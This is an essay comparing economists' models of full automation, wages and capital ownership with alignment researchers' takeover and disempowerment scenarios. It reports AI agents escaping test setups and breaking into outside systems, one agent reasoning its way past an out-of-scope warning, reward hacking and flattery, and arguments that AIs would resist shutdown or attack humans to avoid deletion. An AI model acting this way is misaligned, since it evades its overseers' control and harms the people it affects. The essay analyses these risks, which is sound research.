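# Living with advanced AI or dying from it: the scenarios of economists and alignment researchers

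## What economists and alignment researchers disagree about

Economists and AI alignment researchers have both tried to work out what happens to people once artificial intelligence (AI) can do everything people can do, or much more. Their answers range from slightly higher wages to the death of everyone. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, wrote most of the darker forecasts. Economists mostly describe worlds in which people live on wages, capital or government payments. The two groups have argued in public since 2008 about how fast AI could improve itself and whether property, law and trade would still protect people afterwards.

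### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do or, on looser definitions, nearly every task people get paid for. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Both terms describe an AI's abilities, whereas alignment concerns its goals. An AI is aligned when it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned when it pursues something else. Misalignment need not involve malice. For example, a program is misaligned if its developers trained it to keep customer complaints low and it deletes the complaints.

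In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Disempowerment is a broader term for people permanently losing the ability to steer their own future, whether by force or gradually. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. For example, the people of an island might let machines run the port, the farms and the police. If the machines seize control of all three but keep the islanders fed, that is takeover and disempowerment, but not extinction. If the islanders hand one decision after another to obedient machines until nobody remembers how to run the port, they are disempowered without a takeover. If they order an obedient machine to make a plague for use in a feud, and the plague kills them all, they go extinct without a takeover.

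Some writers use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so their estimates of its probability are not estimates of the probability of extinction alone. Losing an income is different from both, because people whose work nobody will pay for may still own shares, vote and live long lives.

### Two habits of thought

Economists begin with scarcity, prices, incentives and institutions. If a machine can do a clerk's job, they ask what it costs to run, who owns it, what happens to the clerk's wage and whether a court will enforce the contracts. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2021) surveys economic models of how AI could affect output growth, wages and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to wages. It examines the long run and leaves out the transition. It explains why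 the models' predictions differ so starkly, but doesn't make a forecast of its own.

Such models don't specify what kind of agent does the work. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University did not think this a serious defect. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson remarked that economists usually cannot tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or people. He argued that standard models already assume selfish agents who live forever, make no mental mistakes and enforce every deal perfectly, and that economists think they understand how even such agents cooperate, though with somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated agents as "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", when his own whole case concerned what happens when someone redesigns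 the minds inside the boxes.

Alignment researchers start by asking what goals training produces, and what a system with those goals would do if it had the chance. Christiano (2026) describes their worry in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. An agent trained this way could end up caring about something that merely correlates with a high score. It would then have a motive to undermine human control, seek power and hide what it had done. Christiano adds that public evidence from recent incidents suggests the problem is more than theoretical.

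### Instrumental convergence

The argument that an AI with odd goals would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals all give reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the example of an agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi. It can calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them and the electricity to run them. It would calculate no more digits if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and also to stop anyone from changing its goal. People may therefore be in the agent's way even though its goal has nothing to do with them.

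*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro derived the thesis in 2008 from microeconomic theory, not from speculation about machine psychology. He identified four drives that recur in an efficient agent whatever its goal: to become more efficient, to protect the goal from changes, to gain resources and to avoid destruction or shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial aim.

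Researchers disagree about how much follows from instrumental convergence. Many definitions state only that resources and survival are useful for most goals. Predicting that an AI will pursue them requires a further claim, and predicting that it will pursue all the power there is requires a much stronger one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates that last gap by noting that most of us want some money, far fewer rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put the thesis into formal decision theory and found "an element of truth" in it, but perhaps little predictive use, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without first knowing what the agent wants.

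Tarsney makes one large exception, which is that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the danger depends heavily on whether any AI system ever gets such a chance. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent most of their debate on that question.

### From Good to Hanson and Yudkowsky

Economists and alignment researchers have argued over the "intelligence explosion", an idea the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence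 far behind. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned it.

Economists also described very fast growth. In 1998 Hanson modelled an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, in which anyone who buys computers can turn them into skilled workers. Its output doubles within months. But Yudkowsky points out that nothing in the model is smarter than an existing human, so nothing in it can invent something smarter still.

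In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a lone AI project could improve itself enough to take over the world economy. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can suddenly do this. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that a lone AI project would need them too. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's engineers could not use their gains to improve their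 own brains, while an AI could rewrite its own software and expand onto more hardware.

Toward the end of their debate, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, which Hanson calculated as more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or some sixty doublings. He wrote that almost no AI researcher or growth economist would estimate anything like it. Yudkowsky replied that he expected an AI to need some years of work to reach a critical point and to grow much faster after that, and that his argument would hold just as well if the rise took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

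They also disagreed about what would happen to people in a world full of smarter beings. Hanson expected limited property rights, in land or sunlight for example, to survive because the new inhabitants would need them to keep the peace among themselves. Today's people who no longer produced anything (some of them living on as ems) would then hold a tiny fraction of total income, but that would be plenty to survive on in such a rich world. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems, since they could watch all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers. Neither man could point to a case of machines choosing whether to exclude humans. The outcome would depend on how hard it was to single out human property and whether AIs could agree among themselves on whom to exclude.

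The two debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's 2013 report then recast the question of speed as one about returns on investment. It borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron brings about. For AI, *k* stands for the improvement that each round of improvement makes possible:

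- With *k* below 1, each round yields less than the last and progress fizzles out.
- With *k* slightly above 1, growth speeds up but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- With *k* far above 1, the first AI to improve itself sustainably pulls away from everyone else.

Yudkowsky stressed that even the third case could turn out well if the AI's goals were good.

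### September 2026

In late 2026, AI systems can prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, write software and break into computer networks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. That summer, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic disclosed within roughly a week of each other that models had escaped their test setups and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that they were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer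 moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why the reception was so different when the argument was hardly new. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Senators from both US parties took up the warning within about two days, and most Americans had already turned against new data centres.

Critics replied that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this charge but doubts it. The charge fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. The size of his audience is poor evidence for or against his warning. Lichtenberg cites work on "availability cascades", in which a belief gains credibility merely because people keep encountering it, and this can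 happen with true warnings as easily as with false ones.

The warnings also concerned different outcomes. Coxon and Hubinger wrote of AI killing everyone, and Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade. A day after Coxon, Christiano warned of permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) counted Christiano's statement as support for the extinction warning, although it is mainly about disempowerment and the deaths it mentions fall short of extinction.

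### Six positions

Most of the futures that economists and alignment researchers describe fall under one of six positions.

| Position | Capability | Alignment | Institutions | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gains | AI does some tasks and speeds up others; much work still needs people | Good enough for ordinary use | Markets and governments work much as now | Most live on wages, which rise slowly; some lose their jobs |
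| Full automation | AGI does nearly all work more cheaply than people | AI stays under its owners' control | Property and taxation hold | The labour share may fall towards zero; people live on capital or public payments, and those with neither are poor |
| Coexistence by trade and law | AGI or superintelligence, but no one system can overpower all the rest | AI systems may have goals of their own | AI systems find property and contract worth keeping | People survive as owners and trading partners, perhaps with a small share of a vast economy |
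| Takeover | AI strong enough to overpower humanity | Misaligned | Nobody stops it in time | Lethal version: everyone dies. Survivable version: some or all live on under AI control |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people step by step; no sudden leap needed | AI may obey each user and still work against people as a whole | Governments and firms stop depending on people, and then stop serving them | People lose their say by degrees, in comfort or in poverty |
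| Managed slowdown | Superintelligence is possible, but developers hold back | Unsolved now, solvable with time | States and companies agree on limits and check on each other | People keep control and later share in the gains |

The same world could pass through several of these scenarios. Full automation might come first, followed by gradual disempowerment once owners and voters find that nobody needs their cooperation. "Coexistence" can also mean different things. Hanson's version requires only that people have enough to live on. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, want humans to "retain meaningful agency", and they hold that building such a future requires enough stability between rival powers. Most economic models belong in the first two rows, where AI remains somebody's property and does what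 its owner wants.

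## Economists' scenarios, from modest gains to full automation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, gave the best-known estimate at the low end. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he calculated how much AI would add to US total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation needs two numbers:

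productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For example, if AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all tasks by a fifth, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources.

Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of the AI of 2023. About 20% of US work was exposed to AI, and firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of 0.7% over the whole decade. He then lowered the figure to about 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later tasks would be harder.

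Acemoglu's position had changed little by June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports the same 0.55% figure, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher as a result. Acemoglu thought huge productivity gains would require something close to AGI.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, so most of the dispute concerns the inputs. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, the same formula would give 25%. AI agents now write software and prove theorems, which the systems in those early experiments could not do, so the 4.6% is probably out of date as a measure of what AI can do, though it may be less so as a measure of what firms have automated. The formula also leaves out new products and discoveries, which might bring the largest gains.

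So far the economic statistics look more like Acemoglu's forecast than like a takeoff. The Australian economist John Quiggin compares the present to 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (Quiggin, 2026) finds very little productivity growth four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Quiggin also doubts that AI explains the job cuts that companies blame on it. The airline Qantas cited AI when it decided to outsource 850 jobs to India, but Quiggin thinks the decision fits its long record of treating Australian workers badly.

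Studies of individual workplaces are more favourable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI helped professional writers and customer-support agents, with the largest gains going to the weakest or least experienced workers. But it also cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found that chatbots spread fast and hardly changed anyone's earnings or hours. One explanation is the "productivity J-curve", in which firms must first reorganise around a new technology, which is expensive and barely registers in the statistics, and the gains arrive later. If so, weak figures in 2026 would fit both the modest forecast and the early years of a much larger change.

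### Distorted intelligence

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames the way AI companies train their models for the incidents of summer 2026, during which agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The companies' reinforcement learning rewards user approval, engagement or the share of simple tasks completed. These are imperfect measures of what people want, so the model learns to cheat, flatter and sound confident when it is wrong. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was out of scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

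He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He suspects that each round of training for a particular skill, such as coding or legal work, readjusts the whole model, which improves that skill but may make the model worse at others in ways nobody can foresee. He therefore wants simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined jobs. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. He also asks whose objectives an "aligned" model would serve, since the heads of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries.

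In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered each one. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, agrees that people's preferences get into AI through training, because someone always chooses the objective and the people who rate a model's answers impose their own judgement on it. But he rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a machine that very capably pursues a badly specified target is both. AI safety researchers have worried about such machines since Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

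Gans also dislikes the remedy of confining AI to safe domains, which would leave experiments to a few large organisations. He doubts that most people would have any AI to use today if governments had confined it this way from the start. He would rather deal with the harms after they appear. He argues that we have learned to live with people's distortions and can probably learn to live with AI's.

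Gans seems right about the first point. Acemoglu's account of how training goes wrong is close to Christiano's, and a distorted system becomes less dangerous with time only if its abilities stop growing. Acemoglu suspects that the system will get more brittle as people demand more from it, "a brittle house of cards" that would sooner collapse than take over. This is a prediction about engineering. Gans's own optimism depends on mistakes being small enough to learn from, such as a chatbot flattering its users or a break-in that engineers can trace. It would not apply to an AI takeover, which by definition people can't reverse.

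### A race between automation and saving

Acemoglu's formula applies when AI changes a small part of the economy. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ask what happens when it changes all of it. They use AGI in its stricter sense, which covers every human task. They break work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they would measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers comes early in the order, and walking over rough ground comes much later, though it feels effortless to us. As computers improve, a frontier moves along this order. Machines or people can do the tasks behind it, and only people can do the tasks ahead of it.

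F is the share of tasks behind the frontier, K is the number of units of capital (machines, computers, factories), and L is the number of workers. A unit of capital and a worker are equally good at any task that machines can do. The economy needs every task to make the final product, and doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can, and Korinek and Suh set it below 1.

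While workers are scarce, they all do human-only tasks and the machines do the rest. Each automated task then gets K/F units of capital and each human-only task gets L/(1−F) workers. Writing s for (σ−1)/σ, total output is

Y = A × [F × (K/F)^s + (1−F) × (L/(1−F))^s]^(1/s)

where A stands for the general level of technology. A worker earns more than a unit of capital only while the human-only tasks are the thinly staffed ones, that is, while K/F is greater than L/(1−F). Rearranging gives the condition

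K/L > F/(1−F)

If there are 4 units of capital per worker, labour keeps its advantage until F/(1−F) reaches 4, at F = 0.8. Korinek and Suh write the same threshold as (K/L)/(1 + K/L), which is 4/5 here. Past that point, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone. Some people must take jobs that machines also do, and competition lowers every wage to what a unit of capital earns.

When σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the formula simplifies to Y = A / (F²/K + (1−F)²/L). The table lists values of Y for one worker, 4 units of capital and A = 1.

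| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Earnings of one unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Automation at first makes the worker much better off, because machines take over tasks that used scarce labour. The wage peaks when machines can do about 55% of tasks. After that, each newly automated task pushes people into a shrinking set of jobs, and the wage falls by more than half before F reaches 0.8. Output rises until the threshold and then levels off, because the economy has no more machines to put to work.

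The drop can be sharper. One of Korinek and Suh's examples assumes 10 units of capital per worker and tasks that are even harder to substitute for each other. In that example, wages climb steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Someone who looked only at wages during the climb would not see the fall coming.

More capital raises the threshold. If people in the example save until there are 9 units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until F = 0.9, and at F = 0.8 the wage is 3.24 instead of 1. Wages therefore depend on whether saving, which makes labour scarcer, keeps up with automation, which makes it less scarce.

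### Who wins the race

Whether saving can win depends on what the line of tasks looks like at the far end. Korinek and Suh consider two possibilities.

In the first, human work has no maximum complexity. Some tasks always lie ahead of the frontier, though their share falls by a fixed percentage each year. The long-run outcome depends on whether that percentage is high or low compared with how fast people build up capital. With the paper's parameters, capital can grow at most about 18% a year in the long run, and the results are as follows:

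- If the human-only share falls by up to 9% a year, wages grow forever at twice that rate. Faster automation means faster wage growth.
- If it falls by 9% to 18% a year, wages still grow forever, but more slowly the faster automation goes.
- If it falls by more than 18% a year, wages drop to what a unit of capital earns and stay there, and the labour share goes to zero.

The paper states that the labour share converges to one in the middle case. That looks like a slip, because output in that case grows at 18% a year and wages grow more slowly, so the labour share must go to zero even as wages keep rising.

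The second possibility is that human work has a maximum complexity, as it might if the brain's computing power is finite. The frontier then passes the last task in finite time. By then wages have fallen to the earnings of a unit of capital. No amount of saving can prevent this, because extra capital can't make human work scarce once there is no work that only humans can do.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by 1% a year, and output and wages both grow at about 2%, much as they have in rich countries for the past century. The two AGI scenarios reach full automation after 20 years and 5 years, a range taken from Geoffrey Hinton's forecast of May 2023. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both. Wages in the 20-year scenario rise a little, then collapse before the last task is automated. In the 5-year scenario,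 they collapse after about three years. In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks very quickly, then slows down when it reaches a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse at first, but by about year 9 people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start growing again.

With the paper's parameters, the wage collapses from about 1.40 to a floor of 0.50, so workers lose nearly two-thirds of their starting pay. The model doesn't include the prices and needs that would determine whether they could live on the rest. The 18% growth follows from assuming that machines can do all the work of making more machines and that nothing else runs short, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

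Workers do worse when Korinek and Suh drop that last assumption. In this version, production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight, and its owners receive 10% of national income. Even in "business as usual", wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour has permanently lost its advantage. The shortage slows the accumulation of capital, so automation always outpaces it eventually.

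Automating research has the opposite effect. If machines do enough of the work of both invention and production, technology improves faster and faster and wages rise, even if they had collapsed earlier. In the model, output becomes infinite in finite time. Korinek and Suh expect that something in fixed supply would eventually limit both research and production, but they don't model the two effects together, which is the case we would most like to know about.

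Some work could stay human because a government forbids machines to do it, or because people prefer a human judge or priest. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs". In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back, and wages would keep growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output in the early years, but in the long run it would give up nearly everything it could have produced. Rival countries that allowed full automation would by then be far richer, though the model contains only one country.

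All workers in the basic model are alike. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the hardest task they can do, automation reaches them one after another. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the model's wage floor. Average wages could still look healthy for a long time.

### What a worker is worth in computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AGI exists and that computing power ("compute") grows without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do any kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. That amount may be large, so human therapists might keep their jobs even after we know how to automate their work, because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

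Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. Growth can't continue without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people, science and logistics. If the quantity of it stays fixed while the economy expands, its price rises without limit. Accessory work can stay fixed without limiting growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, live performance and fine dining as examples, and thinks academic economics may belong there too.

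He then proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, so moving some compute to it would raise output. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because a trading partner with enough resources can profitably make everything. People may still do bottleneck work alongside the machines, or they may do accessory work that nobody has bothered to automate.

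Once computers do all the bottleneck work, a worker is useful for the compute that he or she saves. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replicate a nurse's work. Employing the nurse frees 100 units for other purposes, so in a competitive market the nurse earns what 100 units of compute can produce. In Restrepo's notation output becomes

Y = A × (compute + compute needed to replicate all human work)

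with a discount for people in accessory jobs. Before AGI, labour and machines multiplied each other's value, so better machines raised wages. Now they simply add up.

This puts a ceiling on wages while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. If replicating one worker takes 10^17 and 4 billion people work, all their labour is equivalent to 4 × 10^26 operations per second. Labour receives half of all income when the world's computers can do that much, and about 1% when they can do a hundred times as much, but the wage is the same in both cases. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10^21 and cites a long-run possibility of 10^54, at which point labour's share of income would be negligible.

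Restrepo agrees with Korinek and Suh that the labour share goes to zero under full automation and that human work keeps some value. Once AI does science, however, Korinek and Suh get explosive growth, while Restrepo gets steady growth at a rate set by the growth of compute. Much of the difference comes from how they set up their models. In Korinek and Suh's model, a richer economy builds more machines, which make it richer still. Restrepo's model has no such feedback loop because it takes the growth of compute as given.

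Both results also depend on whether people want other people to do certain things for them. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for the lack of a human. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist when you could have a tireless system as skilled as the world's best, or keep a sick child away from a better doctor because it was a machine. These examples suit his argument because patients mostly want to be cured. A wedding, a football match or a friend's cooking would be harder cases for him. If people go on spending, say, a tenth of their growing incomes on things that only count when a human does them, the pay for that work rises with the economy and the labour share can't fall below a tenth. Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out such work, since it would be a bottleneck that no amount of compute can automate.

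### Who owns the machines

Korinek and Suh's basic model contains a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household gains more in capital income than it loses in wages. In the table above, its total income rises from 3.20 to 5.00 as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Suppose the household is instead two workers, one who owns 4 units of capital and one who owns none. At the halfway point the first earns 3.20 and the second 2.56. At 0.8 they earn 5.00 and 1.00. If capital then grows by 18% a year, the owner's wealth doubles about every four years while the other worker's wage stays the same. The same divergence occurs in Restrepo's economy, where all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

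The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up this problem in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute it or wars destroy it. Many economists had rejected the argument because capital needs workers. As the rich accumulate more machines, each machine earns less and each worker earns more, which slows the concentration of wealth. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past for this reason. But he could be right about the future, because once machines can do the work alone, capital can accumulate without raising wages.

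Inequality would then also grow among the owners. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and no wages. One saves more and gets into better investments, so its fortune grows at 4% a year while the other's grows at 2%. After a century the first family is seven times as rich. In the past, spendthrift heirs, wars and revolutions broke up many such fortunes. Trammell and Patel point out that AI could make the world more stable and let the rich control their money for much longer. They conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital may be the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme, and that it would have to be global, because owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever the tax was lowest.

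The economic models provide some grounds for doubting this. If human work has a long enough tail of hard tasks and automation is slow enough, production still needs people and the brake keeps working. Demand for human performers and carers could have a similar effect. Limited supplies of land and minerals could also stop capital from growing without limit. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, people stop adding to their capital once its return has fallen far enough, so the fortunes made from machines level off. But this does little to help someone with neither shares nor land, because the owners of the fixed resource still collect their share of income, and wages are lower than they would have been without the shortage.

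Trammell and Patel are more convincing when they argue that wages can't spread the proceeds of full automation. Ruan makes the same point and cites work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in which automation increases wealth inequality as capital owners take more of the gains. A government could instead tax capital and pay everyone an income, or give every citizen shares before wages fall. Either policy would be easier to introduce early, while most voters still earn a living and employers still need them. Acemoglu would intervene even earlier. He and Simon Johnson have argued that the direction of technology is a choice, and that companies could build AI to make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

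### The assumptions behind the models

These models assume that everyone survives full automation. Korinek and Suh fix the amount of labour at 1 however low the wage falls, and Restrepo fixes the number of people with each skill. Neither paper argues for survival, because the question is outside its scope. Other economists, including Charles Jones, have weighed faster growth against a chance of extinction, but they also assume that chance rather than derive it.

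AI also remains property throughout these scenarios. In Korinek and Suh's model, AI is part of the capital that firms rent at the going rate. It has no aims, and its earnings go to its owner. Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work, so it has no aims there either. An alignment researcher would object that agents trained as Acemoglu describes have already pursued their tasks in ways their owners had not permitted. The mathematics would have to change to model machines that sometimes keep their earnings or take money they haven't earned.

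The models also take law for granted, assuming that markets are competitive, courts enforce contracts, and nobody seizes anyone else's computers. Yet Restrepo's list of possible bottleneck work includes decision making, national security and the policing of nations, and his theorem implies that computers end up doing all of it. An owner's title to a data centre would then depend on the AI systems that guard it and on whoever commands those systems. The right of a person with no capital to a public income would depend on them too.

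At least two Nobel laureates in economics think this deserves more attention. Roger Myerson, a game theorist, accepts that AI could greatly raise productivity. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he warns that it could also concentrate power worldwide and undermine vital political institutions unless people take care to strengthen those institutions' local foundations. He thinks the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most cautious. The second of Acemoglu's October questions was about democracy. He argued that if AI will change society even half as much as its makers predict, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He rejected the suggestion that this could be left to experts, competition between companies and the good character of company leaders.

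## Coexistence with misaligned AI through trade, law and incentives

In the economic models of full automation, AI is property with no aims of its own. A few economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked what happens if powerful AI systems have aims that have nothing to do with people. They argue that people could still survive, and perhaps prosper. We already live among companies, governments and strangers who don't care much about us, and mostly they trade with us or tax us because they gain more that way than by robbing or killing us. If AI systems also gain more from peace, they would have a reason to leave people alive even without caring about them.

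Some versions of this argument depend on courts and police that can still make an AI keep its agreements, while others should work even when no human institution can restrain it.

### Why each side would strike first

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, start from current law in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An AI system today belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals differ somewhat from the company's, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, because the company loses any computing time the AI spends on its own goals. An AI that can plan ahead will foresee this and has a reason to resist. But if it resists, the police, the courts and perhaps the army will side with the company. The AI therefore has a reason to disable all of humanity,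 not just its owner, and humans can foresee that too.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which humans and AIs each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to destroy the other side or permanently disable it. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
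| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is better either way, and the same holds for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

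Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it from attacking, because it already expects to be deleted. A treaty against attacking doesn't help either, because the winner of a war would leave no court that could enforce it.

Humans could instead give AIs a right against deletion, much as they protect animals from cruelty. Salib and Goldstein show that this works only for some payoffs. Suppose humans make the AIs work for them, a one-sided victory worth 5,000, but the law obliges them to give up 1,500 of that in better treatment. The AIs then get 1,500 by obeying, which beats the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. Humans keep 3,500, which beats the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so the peace holds. Now suppose a one-sided victory is worth only 3,999. Humans still have to give up more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, but this leaves them with less than 3,000. They would rather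 ignore the AIs, but the AIs would then do best by attacking.

AIs would also have reason to doubt such a promise, because every improvement in their treatment requires humans to give something up. If humans expect AIs to become stronger, humans have a reason to attack while they are still ahead.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. Companies already have these rights, and nobody first had to decide whether companies can suffer.

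Ordinary trade involves a small prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who receives the goods first can refuse to pay, and a seller who receives the money first can refuse to deliver. If both expect this, they won't trade, even when the buyer values the goods six times as much as the seller does. Contract law solves the problem by letting the cheated party sue. Under such law, an AI that needs computing power could design a vaccine for people who own computers in exchange for time on them. Neither side has to trust the other much, because a court can enforce a deal of that size.

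In the new game, each trade gives both sides 3, and they can go on trading until one of them attacks.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start. Trading is now the better choice if the other side is going to trade too.

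This calculation treats a gain in ten years as worth the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just raise the number of trades required, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If *d* is the discount factor, meaning the value now of a payoff of 1 at the next trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, this is a modest requirement, equivalent to valuing a payoff a year away at about 80% of the same payoff today. With one trade a year, that figure would have to be above 99.94%, which is extreme.

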